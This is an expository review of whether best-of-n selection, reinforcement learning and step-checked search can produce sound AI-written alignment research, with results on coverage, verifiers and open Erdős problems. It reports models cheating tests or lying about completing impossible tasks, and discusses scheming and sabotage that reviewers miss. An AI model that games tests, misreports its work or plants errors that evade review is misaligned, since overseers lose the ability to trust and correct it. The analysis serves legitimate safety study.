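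In 2022 Leike proposed a "minimal viable product" for alignment, an AI system aligned well enough to speed up research on aligning more capable ones. Carlsmith (2025), in *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?*, uses the term for a system that can safely do such research at least as well as top human experts. He thinks people may be too slow and too few to finish the research in time. Part of Leike's idea was large-scale best-of-n, which relies on evaluation being easier than generation. He asked what the best of 100 or 1,000,000 alignment ideas from a future language model would look like.

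In the discussion that followed, one commenter objected with a count. Consider every text of 10,000 bits, which is about 1,250 characters. Perhaps 2^1000 of these texts are coherent English, 2^200 are alignment proposals that look promising to a human reviewer, and 2^100 are proposals that would actually work. The share of promising-looking proposals that work is then

$$\frac{2^{100}}{2^{200}} = 2^{-100} \approx 8 \times 10^{-31}$$

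Narrowing the promising proposals to the working ones would mean halving the pool a hundred times, each time keeping the half with the working proposals. A reviewer who picks proposals by how promising they look can't do this, however many he reads. The commenter thought something else might be able to, such as an AI system that works the way the most truthful human researchers do.

The figures are invented. A second sceptic gave a general reason to expect a huge ratio, which is that each complicated requirement exponentially shrinks the set of texts that qualify, and "looks good and is good" has one more such requirement than "looks good".

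An optimist replied that, by the same count, nearly all of human researchers' persuasive proposals would be wrong too. He thought this "kind of true and kind of not true". His reply points to a weakness in the count, which treats all persuasive texts as equally likely, although nobody writes proposals by drawing texts at random. An estimate should instead compare how often a particular generator writes sound proposals with how often it writes persuasive but flawed ones.

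Suppose a generator writes a thousand proposals, of which 20 are sound, 200 are flawed but persuasive, and 780 are plainly flawed. A committee that can reject only the plainly flawed ones keeps 220. A random pick from these is sound 9% of the time, compared with 2% for a random pick from all thousand. Generating a million proposals in the same proportions wouldn't raise the 9%, because the committee still couldn't tell the sound proposals from the persuasive but flawed ones. If closer study let it reject nine in ten of the persuasive but flawed proposals, the pick would be sound 50% of the time.

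Several replies therefore concerned the quality of the scrutiny. The commenter who made the count guessed that fewer proposals would persuade a judge who had more time, with the number falling from 2^300 during training to 2^250 after an expert had thought for a day and 2^150 after five years. On those guesses, persuasive proposals would still vastly outnumber sound ones. The optimist conceded that fooling people is obviously easier than doing good work when the evaluation is short. But he thought good work soon becomes the easier way to convince people when the evaluation is long and well-informed critics point out holes.

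Another sceptic doubted that people know when to stop scrutinising, because they accept informal arguments too easily. He gave the example of AES, a widely used encryption standard. He guessed that designing it took roughly a tenth of the effort that went into learning to recognise a good encryption system, including finding the attacks that such a system must resist. Even now, nobody can prove that AES is secure. The optimist maintained that recognising a good encryption system is still easier than inventing one. Both can be right, because the sceptic was counting the effort of learning how to judge such systems, while the optimist was counting only the effort of judging one once people know how. Much of the knowledge needed to judge ways of aligning very capable AI systems may not exist yet.

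Leike agreed that people will eventually find it very difficult to tell sound AI-written alignment proposals from unsound ones that look just as good. He thought unaided people would probably approve some bad proposals, even from the first useful systems, though he didn't rule out that they could avoid it. He hoped people with AI assistants would do better. He considered wrongly approving a bad proposal far worse than wrongly rejecting a good one, because developers can make up for rejected proposals by generating more. This is a version of Christiano's "try again", and it also depends on the judge seldom mistaking a bad proposal for a clearly good one.

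Optimists also argued, as Leike does, that human researchers could not convince one another if good proposals were so hard to recognise. A sceptic replied that human authors make honest mistakes, and that their proposals have probably not been selected for looking sound while being unsound.

### Mistakes that survive review

Bowkis and colleagues develop that answer while supposing that the AI systems doing the research are not scheming, which they define as covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. In the plan they examine, each generation of AI agents works with human researchers to produce a safety assessment of the next generation, an estimate of the probability that it isn't scheming. If the assessment is good enough, developers deploy the new agents, which then help assess their successors. Over time, the agents take on more of the research and people mostly evaluate it.

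They think the weak point is work they call "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks". Fuzzy tasks have no clear criteria for success, but some are still easy to supervise. For example, people can tell whether a picture contains a bus, even if they can't define what a bus looks like. Human judgment is systematically wrong on the hard-to-supervise ones, such as deciding how much an experiment on one AI model shows about whether another will behave safely.

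Scientists have misjudged such matters for long periods. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the aether, a supposed medium for light waves, until the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 led them to abandon it. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers can't count on a similar chance to correct their mistakes, because deploying a dangerous system may be what exposes an overconfident assessment.

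Human research also contains undetected errors, but the paper gives five reasons to expect errors in AI research to be harder to find. The most relevant to selection is optimisation pressure. Training on human feedback pushes AI-generated research towards whatever looks correct to reviewers, so the mistakes that remain tend to be the ones reviewers are least likely to catch.

Filtering alone has a mild form of this effect. In the example of the thousand proposals, most of the flawed ones are plainly flawed before review, but afterwards the only flawed ones left have flaws the committee can't see. Even so, filtering raises the share of sound proposals from 2% to 9%. Training on the committee's approval could do more damage. It discourages the generator from producing the 780 plainly flawed proposals, but rewards sound replacements no more than persuasive but flawed ones. If the persuasive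 but flawed ones are easier to write, sound proposals could become a smaller share of what the committee approves.

AI agents may also make what the paper calls alien mistakes, which reviewers miss because a human researcher would be unlikely to make them. For example, an agent might name a scheming test's file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal its purpose to the model taking the test. Agents can also produce far more research than people, so there are more errors to find and reviewers are under pressure to work quickly. And the alignment of a superhuman system may rest on arguments that people can't follow.

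The remaining reason is that AI-written research may share more hidden assumptions than human research, because the agents have the same weights, training processes and data. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers, each giving evidence that the next system is not scheming. Suppose each has a 20% chance of being misleading. If the chances were independent, all ten would be misleading about once in ten million times. If all ten rely on one assumption that has a 20% chance of being false, they would all be misleading one time in five. A selector that checks the papers one by one could approve each at its stated confidence and still leave the overall assessment badly wrong. Asking an agent to pick the few most important papers would make the evidence easier to combine, but people would have to trust the agent's choice.

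The paper cites current models' behaviour on tasks they can't complete as evidence that they already make such errors. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.7 tries to cheat the tests 45% of the time when it faces an impossible coding task, and OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 lies about having completed such a task in 29% of samples. In best-of-n on an impossible task, no sample can contain a working solution, so presence fails completely. If each of ten samples independently had a 45% chance of containing an attempt to cheat, at least one would contain an attempt 99.7% of the time. If the attempt succeeded, a selector that relied on the tests would choose it over an honest admission of failure.

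Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that reviewers can catch many of these errors fairly easily today. They predict that harder tasks will produce errors that reviewers miss, but they report no experiment that tests this. They propose some tests, including one in which a red team would have an AI agent hide errors in a collection of research papers and a blue team with AI assistance would try to find them. They identify two broad remedies, training agents on easier tasks in the hope that the skill carries over and breaking hard judgments into easier ones, but consider both unproven for this purpose.

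### Where the two views part

Behind the arguments lie five questions of fact:

1. How often does the generator produce an acceptable answer? If stronger models make good answers common on hard problems, the presence argument matters much less.
2. When no complete answer is likely, are good steps enough? Guided search might assemble an answer that the generator would almost never write in one attempt.
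3. How well can a weak selector tell right from wrong? It has to reject persuasive errors as well as plain ones.
4. When does choosing harder make the choice worse? Optimists need the selector's score to keep tracking quality as the number of candidates grows.
5. What happens on tasks where the judge can't recognise a good answer unaided? Optimists expect AI assistance to make up the difference, while sceptics expect the most important flaws to escape the assistants too.

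## How often the generator produces an acceptable answer

Researchers can estimate how often a generator produces an acceptable answer by sampling it repeatedly. If it solves a problem in 300 of 1,000 samples, its probability p of solving that problem in one sample is about 0.3. A thousand straight failures are less informative, because a generator with p = 0.001 would produce them about 37% of the time. The true probability could be one in a thousand, one in a billion or zero.

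### The most that selection can add

The n-fold limit on how much best-of-n can raise the chance of an acceptable answer holds for any class of answers. Let A be the class, for example all correct answers, and let π(A) be the probability that a single sample falls in it. Best-of-n returns one of its n samples, so it can return a member of A only if at least one sample is in A. The chance of that is no greater than the sum of the n separate chances:

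$$P(\text{returned answer in } A) \;\le\; P(\text{some } y_i \text{ in } A) \;\le\; \sum_{i=1}^{n} P(y_i \in A) \;=\; n\,\pi(A)$$

The limit holds even for a perfect selector, because the derivation doesn't depend on how the selector chooses. It also holds when the samples are not independent, and it applies to unwanted answers as well as acceptable ones. If one in a billion of a generator's answers contains hidden sabotage, best-of-1,000 returns sabotage at most once in a million uses, even if the selector always prefers it. Training the generator on the same selector's scores could push the rate of sabotage above that limit.

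The commenter who counted texts thought that narrowing the promising alignment proposals to the working ones would take a hundred halvings. Best-of-n with a perfect judge achieves at most log₂ n halvings, which is about twenty for a million samples. The generator would have to supply the other eighty by producing working proposals far more often than a uniform draw would.

An imperfect selector faces a further limit, the lower bound that Huang and colleagues prove on the loss of quality. It depends on their coverage coefficient C, which is 1/p when the target is a single answer of probability p, and on the selector's average squared error ε². With J for average true quality, π\* for the target distribution and π̂ for the distribution of selected answers, there are cases in which

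$$J(\pi^{*}) - J(\hat{\pi}) \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{4}\sqrt{C \cdot \varepsilon^{2}}$$

Suppose quality runs from 0 to 1, p is 0.01 and ε² is 0.0004 (a typical error of 0.02). Then C is 100 and the loss is at least ¼ · √(100 × 0.0004) = 0.05. If p is only 0.0004, C is 2,500 and the same selector can lose at least 0.25.

Rarity matters because ε², the selector's squared error, is averaged over everything the generator writes, so errors on rare answers hardly affect it. A selector that misjudges only the good 1% of answers, by 0.2 each, has an ε² of 0.01 × 0.2² = 0.0004. If only 0.04% of answers are good, a selector can be wrong by a full point about every one of them and have the same ε². A developer who tested that selector on ordinary samples would think it very accurate.

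This worst-case bound applies when C is at least 16, and it shows only that some combination of true reward and flawed selector produces the loss. A selector that makes most of its mistakes on bad answers may do much better. Huang and colleagues note that average squared error may not be the tightest way to measure a selector's faults, in which case their bounds are conservative. Best-of-n can also do worse than the bound requires, particularly when n is large. For a selector that makes no errors, the bound is zero however rare good answers are, and their rarity only increases the number of samples needed.

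### What repeated sampling found in 2024

Brown and colleagues measured coverage on a large scale, drawing up to 10,000 samples per problem. If c of the N samples for a problem are correct, they estimate the chance that k samples would include a correct one as

$$1 - \binom{N-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{N}{k}$$

and average this over the problems. The subtracted term is the chance that k samples picked at random from the N are all wrong.

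On 128 problems from MATH, a collection of mathematics word problems, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage (the share of problems with at least one correct answer) rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.44% (126 problems) with 10,000. The model must have solved most of the roughly twenty additional problems less than once per hundred attempts, so anyone who had asked it only a few times would have concluded that it couldn't solve them.

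Weaker models and harder tasks gave a wider range of results:

| Generator | Task | Coverage, one sample | Coverage, many samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | Real software faults (SWE-bench Lite) | 15.9% | 56% with 250 |
| Pythia-160M | MATH | 0.27% | 57% with 10,000 |
| Gemma-2B | Competitive programming (CodeContests) | 0.02% | 7.1% with 10,000 |
| Eight Pythia models | Competitive programming (CodeContests) | 0% | 0% with 10,000 |

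Brown and colleagues suspect that the Pythia models failed because their training data contained less code. The models' p on these programming problems was either zero or too small to detect with 10,000 samples.

For most models and tasks, a simple formula described how coverage c grew with the number of samples k:

$$\log c \approx a k^{b}$$

where a and b are constants fitted to the data. The growth is gradual although, on any one problem, the chance of success climbs from near zero to near one as k passes through the region of 1/p. The likely explanation is that different problems have values of p spread over several orders of magnitude. Each tenfold increase in samples then brings another batch of problems within reach.

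Selectors gained little accuracy from these extra answers. Brown and colleagues tried majority voting (choosing the most common final answer), best-of-n with an 8-billion-parameter reward model, and a vote weighted by the reward model's scores. While Llama's coverage on MATH rose by more than 15 points, the largest gain from any of these methods was from 40.50% to 41.41%. The selection shortfall therefore grew from about 42 points to 57. Majority voting was bound to miss the new answers, because an answer that appears once in a thousand samples is never the most common. The reward model could have picked out these rare answers, but it failed to identify them as correct.

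On the software faults, where a test suite selected the answers, the gain in coverage also raised accuracy. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 16% of the faults with one attempt. With 250 attempts, it solved more than the 43% solved by the best single-attempt system at the time.

These coverage figures depend on how answers are checked. Of 122 CodeContests problems with known correct Python solutions, 35 had at least one such solution that failed the official tests. A coverage score can therefore miss acceptable programs that the generator wrote.

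### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Measured coverage can also be too high in mathematics, because researchers usually check only the final answer, and a model that tries thousands of times may get it right by luck. Answers on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition often used as an AI benchmark, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so uniform random guessing would have a 23% chance of producing the right answer within 256 tries and a 64% chance within 1,024.

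A correct answer reached by luck is also of little use to a selector that reads the reasoning. Brown and colleagues point out that if models reached correct answers through nonsense, checking an answer might be no easier than solving the problem. They therefore graded by hand the reasoning behind 105 correct answers that Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave to grade-school math problems from the GSM8K benchmark, and found it valid for 96. On the five problems that the model solved at most 10% of the time, the reasoning was valid for 11 of 15 answers. Three of the four answers with invalid reasoning came from a problem whose answer key was wrong.

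Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, read every solution that reached the right answer on the GSM8K problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of its samples. For 24 of 25 such problems, at least one solution was properly reasoned. The same was true for five of six AIME problems that were equally hard for the model, excluding a seventh where skipped steps made the reasoning ambiguous.

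Luck therefore explains little of the coverage in the range these checks examined, though the AIME sample is very small. Neither check covered answers that appear once in several thousand samples. Pythia-160M's 57% on MATH is the least trustworthy figure, because a tiny model that is right about once in 370 attempts could guess many short numerical answers correctly.

### Whether training goes beyond what sampling can find

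Best-of-n leaves p unchanged, but training can raise it. Much of the recent progress models have made in mathematics and programming comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model samples answers, a program checks each against a known answer or a set of tests, and training makes the successful samples more likely. Researchers disagree about whether this lets a model find solutions it couldn't find before or only makes it more likely to produce solutions it could already find.

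Yue and colleagues argued for the second view by comparing models before and after such training. The trained models did better with one sample per problem, but the original "base" models overtook them on every benchmark when given tens or hundreds of samples. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about nine points at 128 samples. On AIME, trained models that began nearly 30 points ahead also eventually fell behind.

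Both results can hold at once. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems in 5% of its samples, and training raises its success rate to 90% on the first problem but cuts it to 0.01% on the second. Average accuracy on a single sample rises from 5% to 45%. But with a hundred samples per problem, the base model has a 99% chance of solving each problem at least once. The trained model is almost certain to solve the first but has only about a 1% chance of solving the second, so its coverage is about 50%.

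The best generator can therefore depend on the selector. A perfect selector choosing from many sampled answers might find a correct one more often with the base model, while a poor selector would do better with the trained model, whose typical answer is more likely to be right.

Yue and colleagues stress that the base models succeeded with a practical number of samples, 128 or 1,024. They also found that the base models already assigned substantial probability to the trained models' reasoning. Distillation, which trains a model on solutions written by a stronger one, did widen the range of problems a model could solve.

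Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, explain why training on successes may have this limit. A common algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of answers to each problem and gives each a reward r of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. It then computes each answer's "advantage", which determines whether training makes that answer more or less likely:

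$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r + \epsilon}$$

Here r̄ and σ_r are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. In a group of eight with one correct answer, the correct one gets an advantage of about 2.6 and each wrong one about −0.4. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the rewards.

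Like best-of-n, this kind of training therefore needs at least one correct answer among the samples. With p = 0.001, a group of eight samples contains a correct answer only 0.8% of the time. Training has two advantages over selection. A success makes later successes more likely, and practice on problems the model can solve may help it with those it can't.

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, looked for problems that training had newly brought within reach. They found 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong before training, when it wrote its single most probable answer, and right afterwards. They then drew 64 samples per problem from the untrained model:

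| Samples per problem | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the 29 problems solved | 23.5% | 60% | 78% | 91% | 97% | 100% |

The untrained model could already solve all 29 problems. But they were a lenient test of the limit, because they are at grade-school level and the untrained model solved them in nearly a quarter of its samples on average. To test whether training can add new solutions, researchers need problems on which the base model fails hundreds of times.

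Du and colleagues also found that much of the early improvement in a related model came from formatting. The grader accepted an answer only inside a particular wrapper, and training taught the model to use it. They raised the base model's strict score from 5.0% to 19.2% without training by strengthening a few of its internal features, mostly ones linked to layout. The trained model scored 17.5%. Accuracy regardless of format changed much less. After another 2,000 training steps, however, that accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, which they consider a modest but real gain in reasoning. This gain doesn't establish whether the model could now solve problems that had been beyond it, because it could also come from succeeding more often on problems already within its range.

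Cai and colleagues used problems on which models had failed hundreds of times. In each of three rounds, they sorted training problems by how many samples the model needed to solve them, up to 256. They then had a teacher model write solutions to twenty problems, ten near the edge of the model's range and ten just beyond it. The model trained on those solutions before going through ordinary reinforcement learning. Across five models and three mathematics benchmarks, average coverage at 256 samples rose by 9.8 points. With ordinary reinforcement learning alone, it fell by 0.5 points.

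By their count, the base models had failed on 538 problems, and 226 of these became solvable. The number of unsolved problems fell only to 350, so about 38 problems that the base models had solved were no longer solved. Some of the changes in both directions are due to chance, since a model with a 1/256 probability of solving a problem on each sample fails on all 256 samples about 37% of the time.

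Results for ordinary reinforcement learning also vary widely around the average. This training raised Qwen3-8B's coverage on AIME 2025 from 12.2% to 36.7%, a larger gain than the version with a teacher produced, but lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's coverage on AIME 2024 from 53.3% to 36.7%. Each competition has only thirty problems, but the results don't fit a rule that such training never extends a model's range.

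The base scores may also partly reflect the test setup. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a newer model built for reasoning, solved 15.2% of one benchmark's problems on the first attempt, while the older Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 49.8%. Something in the setup, perhaps a limit on answer length, may have lowered the newer model's score, and part of its improvement could come from adapting to that setup.

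Cai and colleagues also cite more favourable findings from 2025. Liu and colleagues reported in *ProRL* that longer, carefully controlled reinforcement learning expands what a model can solve. Wen and colleagues reported that training on final answers also encourages correct reasoning, an improvement that may not show up in a score based only on final answers.

The evidence most strongly supports the claim that short training on a model's own successes mostly makes its existing solutions more frequent. Longer training or outside help may also teach it new ones. The clearest examples of new solutions came from adding a teacher's solutions, which supplied correct answers the model had failed to produce. On a superhuman task, people couldn't write those solutions, and developers might have no stronger model to provide them.

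### Problems that nobody has solved

All of these benchmarks have known answers, so an acceptable answer exists, and the models may have seen similar ones in training. Neither can be assumed for open problems. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) presents a benchmark of 68 mathematical conjectures that were all open in August 2026. Most come from the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who catalogues Erdős's problems, selected those he thought most interesting and difficult. An AI system must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, so correct answers are recognized almost perfectly, and the results depend almost entirely on whether the system produces one.

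Epoch AI gave five models one attempt at each of the 68 conjectures, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours of working time. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Each attempt involves much more than one sample, because the model works as an agent, writing arguments, running computations, testing Lean code and revising until it succeeds or runs out of budget.

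Epoch AI then made more attempts with GPT-6 Astra, with larger budgets and varying setups. Counting every attempt, the model solved five of the 68:

| Conjecture | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproof | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproof | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proof | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $617 |

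Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* reports that the model solved none of the other 63 conjectures. The model completed two to five attempts at each of 56 of them, for a total of 172. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000.

The results are far more uneven than the headline score of 3% suggests. Adamczewski and Bloom estimate that a solution costs about $10,000 on average, given a 3% chance of success and a cost of $300 per attempt. Iyengar's warning about averages applies to this estimate, because every attempt on conjecture 74 succeeded, while on most of the others $10,000 would probably pay for about thirty failed attempts.

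The generator's chance of solving each remaining conjecture is hard to estimate. If the average chance of success had been above about 1.7% per attempt, 172 straight failures would have had less than a 5% probability. But three failures on one conjecture reveal very little about it, and a few might be solvable in ten attempts while others never would be. At $300 per attempt, a conjecture with a 0.001 chance of success per attempt would cost about $300,000 to solve on average, so whether a probability is usable depends on the budget.

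The strict check also makes acceptable answers rarer. When an OpenAI model disproved another of Erdős's conjectures, about distances between points in the plane, its argument took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose. The later Lean version took 1.2 million lines of code, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep result that the argument relied on. A generator may therefore find a correct proof but lack the resources to write it in a form the checker accepts. This is a drawback of Christiano's rule that the judge should accept only clear cases. Adamczewski and Bloom say that their scores may substantially underestimate mathematical ability for this reason.

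How often AI systems produce an acceptable answer to such problems has changed quickly. In January 2026, the mathematician Terence Tao estimated that AI tools could solve only 1–2% of the open Erdős problems with minimal human help, according to The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem*. The problems they could solve were mostly obscure ones that few people had tried. By 29 October, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of the 68 harder problems Bloom selected as solved, by people or AI systems. Many of the solutions came from the more than 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month.

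Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) relays OpenAI's claim that a single agent, given a single prompt, produced almost all of 372 new results. If so, the model needed little help to find them. But estimating its p would also require the number of failed attempts, and Adamczewski and Bloom complain that AI companies often leave such numbers out. Lean could check any proof a model wrote for the 51 conjectures that remain open, but nobody knows how many attempts a model would need to produce a correct one.

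## Whether good steps are enough when no whole answer is likely

A generator can be very unlikely to produce a whole correct proof even though it is fairly likely to get each step right. In guided search, the selector chooses after every step, so the generator only has to supply a good next step. This is the optimists' best reply to the argument that selection requires a generator that already does the task acceptably.

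### Ten steps at even odds

Suppose a problem takes ten steps, and the generator gets each one right with probability 0.5 if the earlier ones are right. A complete answer is then correct with probability 0.5^10, or 1 in 1,024. Sampling whole answers would take 1,024 attempts on average, or 10,240 steps. With a checker that judges single steps without error, the system can redraw each step until it gets a right one. Each step then takes two draws on average, so the whole answer takes an average of 20.

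*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) describes the same contrast with two coverage coefficients, which in the example are 1,024 for whole answers and 2 for steps. With perfect scores for partial answers, the computation needed to choose step by step depends on the coefficient for steps and grows only in proportion to the number of steps.

The n-fold limit on selection now applies to each step separately. With n candidates at each of L steps, selection can raise the probability of a complete answer by a factor of up to n^L. Four candidates at each of ten steps allow about a millionfold increase with only forty step draws. The same limit applies to unwanted answers. With four candidates at each of fifteen steps, it is about a billionfold, so it no longer rules out even sabotage that had a one-in-a-billion probability before selection.

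All this assumes a reliable checker. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) writes a step verifier's estimate that a whole solution is correct as a product:

$$V(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} V(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Each factor is the probability that step t is correct, given that the earlier steps are. If the steps a checker accepts are right 95% of the time, a ten-step answer is right about 60% of the time (0.95^10) and a fifty-step answer about 8% of the time. For a fifty-step answer to be right 90% of the time, accepted steps would have to be right 99.8% of the time.

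The checker also has to be better when good steps are rarer. Suppose it accepts every right step. For 95% of the steps it accepts to be right, it has to reject about 95% of the wrong ones if half of the proposed steps are right, and 99.4% if only a tenth are.

Finally, suppose the fourth step needs an idea that the generator produces once in a million draws. A perfect checker would keep rejecting steps until the budget ran out, but a checker that passes one wrong step in twenty would accept a wrong fourth step after about twenty draws. The rest of the answer would then build on that mistake.

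Guided search still needs a model that already produces good steps, even if it rarely produces a whole good answer. It also needs a better selector, because the selector has to judge unfinished work correctly many times in a row. Breaking a rare idea into smaller, likelier steps may help, but the selector then has to recognise that a fragment of the idea is worth pursuing, which may be hard without already having the idea.

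### What a trained step checker can guarantee

Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026), in *Verify to Amplify*, turn this reasoning into a theorem. They call a generator G "α-good" for a problem x if, whenever the steps so far are correct, its next step is correct with probability at least α:

$$\Pr_{\tau_{\ell+1} \sim G(x,\tau_1,\ldots,\tau_\ell)}\left[\mathcal{O}(x,\tau_1,\ldots,\tau_{\ell+1}) = \text{YES}\right] \ge \alpha \quad \text{for every } \ell < L$$

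Here τ_1 to τ_ℓ are the steps so far, L is the number of steps in a full answer, and O is an oracle, such as a human expert, that checks whether the latest step is correct. The generator in the ten-step example is 0.5-good. Balcan and colleagues observe that an α-good generator may write a fully correct answer with probability only α^L.

For each step, their system keeps asking for candidates until the checker accepts one. If the checker accepts none after about (1/α) · ln(L/δ) tries, where δ is the tolerated risk of giving up through bad luck, the system answers "I don't know". For L = 10 steps, α = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, the limit is 14 tries per step.

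Suppose the generator is α-good on a share γ of problems. Let ε_s be the chance that the trained checker accepts a wrong step at some point while working on a problem, and ε_c the chance that it rejects a right one. The theorem says that, with probability at least 1 − δ, training produces a system that

- gives a wrong answer with probability at most ε_s, and
- says "I don't know" with probability at most (1 − γ) + ε_c + ε_s + δ.

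With γ = 0.8, ε_s = 0.01, ε_c = 0.04 and δ = 0.01, at most 1% of answers are wrong and the system declines at most 26% of problems. As with Leike's research proposals, a wrong acceptance is far worse than a wrong rejection, after which the system can usually try again.

Errors still compound under the theorem, because ε_s is the error permitted over a whole problem. Keeping it to 1% over ten steps requires a checker that errs about once in a thousand steps. That reliability has to come from training, which takes more problems as the permitted error shrinks.

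The result also holds for a set of generators, provided that at each step at least one of them proposes a correct step with probability α. One might be good at calculus and another at induction, so together they could solve a problem that neither could solve alone. This loosens the presence condition, since a step that one generator almost never finds may be one that another finds often.

The result depends on several assumptions. The first is that the class of checkers being trained includes one that agrees with the oracle about every step. Whether a small model can do this when judging a much stronger one is the question in dispute.

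Training also requires the oracle to label the steps that the generator proposes. If each training problem has only a few correct solutions, a complete set of them can replace the oracle. Either way, someone must already be able to judge or solve the training problems, so a committee that can't tell sound research from unsound research couldn't supply the labels. The guarantee also covers only new problems from the same distribution as the training problems.

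The definition of α-good also rules out dead ends, because every correct beginning must have a fair chance of a correct continuation. A checker that tests only logic would accept ten true but useless statements. Balcan and colleagues therefore consider the definition most relevant where the oracle checks for progress as well as validity. *PRISM* (2026) similarly prompts its judge model to mark a useful correct step +1, a wrong step −1, and a correct step that doesn't advance the solution 0. Judging progress is harder than judging logic because the judge needs some idea of where the solution is going.

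How the checker learns also matters. Balcan and colleagues prove that studying a perfect checker's sessions can be a poor substitute for practice with feedback. When the learner wrongly rejects a step, the generator may respond with kinds of steps that never appeared in those sessions, and the learner then accepts bad ones. Requiring that the learner never accept a wrong step can also lead to many more mistakes overall. With 1,000 candidate checkers, a learner that treats wrong acceptances and wrong rejections alike makes at most about 10 mistakes before it settles on a correct checker, while one that may never accept a wrong step can make 999. In the example behind the 999 figure, allowing a single wrong acceptance reduces the total to one mistake.

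### When the selector notices an error too late

The oracle in that theorem evaluates each step immediately. Many selectors instead estimate how likely a partial answer is to end well, and a bad step may not lower the estimate until later. Rohatgi and colleagues construct a case in which the score always lags by one step. The score then provides no information about which next step to choose, so guided sampling returns exactly what the generator would produce on its own.

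The late score still shows that the previous step was bad, so they let the search go back. Their algorithm, VGB, takes a random walk through the tree of partial answers. The weight for moving forward to a given next step is the generator's probability for that step times the selector's score for the result. The weight for moving back one step is the selector's score for the current position. In the lagging case, every continuation after a bad step scores poorly compared with the current position, so the walk tends to go back and try something else.

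Rohatgi and colleagues prove that VGB avoids the build-up of errors if the scores of partial answers stay within a constant factor of the truth and the scores of complete answers are exact. The computation required grows roughly with the cube of the answer's length, or with the square in a refined version. They also show that no efficient algorithm can offer a useful guarantee if all it can assume is that the selector is accurate on average over the generator's own text. Their weaker theorem doesn't need exact final scores, but it requires the selector to be accurate on the partial answers that lead to good ones, which a poor generator seldom writes. Their experiments are small, with tasks such as completing strings of brackets and using a half-billion-parameter model to write test cases for a Python function.

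*CORE* (2026) backtracks more selectively: when a line of reasoning fails, its search records which earlier decision has to change and which combination of decisions never to try again. On five tasks with generators of 7 and 8 billion parameters, it solved more problems with fewer verifier calls than Tree of Thoughts, an earlier search method. Its guarantees depend on a sound verifier. A mistaken explanation of a failure could permanently rule out the right path, and the paper lists auditing the explanations as future work.

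### How reliably current models judge steps

On hard mathematics, real checkers fall far short of the reliability that long answers need. For *Hard2Verify* (2025), people spent more than 500 hours labelling the steps of solutions that frontier models had written to recent, difficult problems. According to *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026), the benchmark contains 200 proofs for 80 problems at the level of mathematical olympiads and the Putnam competition. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a model trained to score steps, had led an older error-finding benchmark with a score of 78.3, but it scored 37.3 on the same task in Hard2Verify. A selector's record on ordinary problems is therefore a poor guide to how it will do on hard ones.

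Newer general-purpose models do better, though on a different test. *LeanPRM* (2026) measured how often Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol labelled every step of a proof correctly. The four models' averages ranged from 71.7% to 80.3%. If the proofs had ten steps each and the errors were independent, 80% would mean about 98% accuracy per step. That is somewhat better than the 95% in the worked example, but these models are among the strongest available, so they aren't weak selectors.

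Checking a proof step by step can catch errors that a single reading misses. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) used 21 proofs, 10 of them invalid. A model that judged each proof as a whole caught 8 of the 10. The other two presented false mathematics in a rigorous-looking format, on a subject the model didn't know well. An agent that went through the steps and traced every piece of outside knowledge rejected all 10. But the sample is tiny, and a checker that missed a quarter of invalid proofs would still catch all 10 about 6% of the time.

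Finer checking helps more on some benchmarks than on others. *Pseudo-Formalization* rewrites a proof as separate modules and checks each one. This method found every known error in a larger share of proofs than ordinary checking did on ArxivMathGradingBench, but only matched ordinary checking on Hard2Verify.

### Choosing, shifting and writing

Suppose a large model gives a good opening word a probability of 0.001. If a small model only picks from four sampled words, it can choose the good one at most 0.4% of the time. It can exceed that limit only by changing the large model's probabilities or writing the word itself.

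Proxy tuning changes the probabilities. Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, combine a large untuned model M with a small tuned model M⁺ and the small model's untuned version M⁻. Each model gives every possible next token a raw score s, and a function called softmax converts scores into probabilities:

$$p(X_t \mid x_{<t}) = \text{softmax}\left[s_M + (s_{M^+} - s_{M^-})\right]$$

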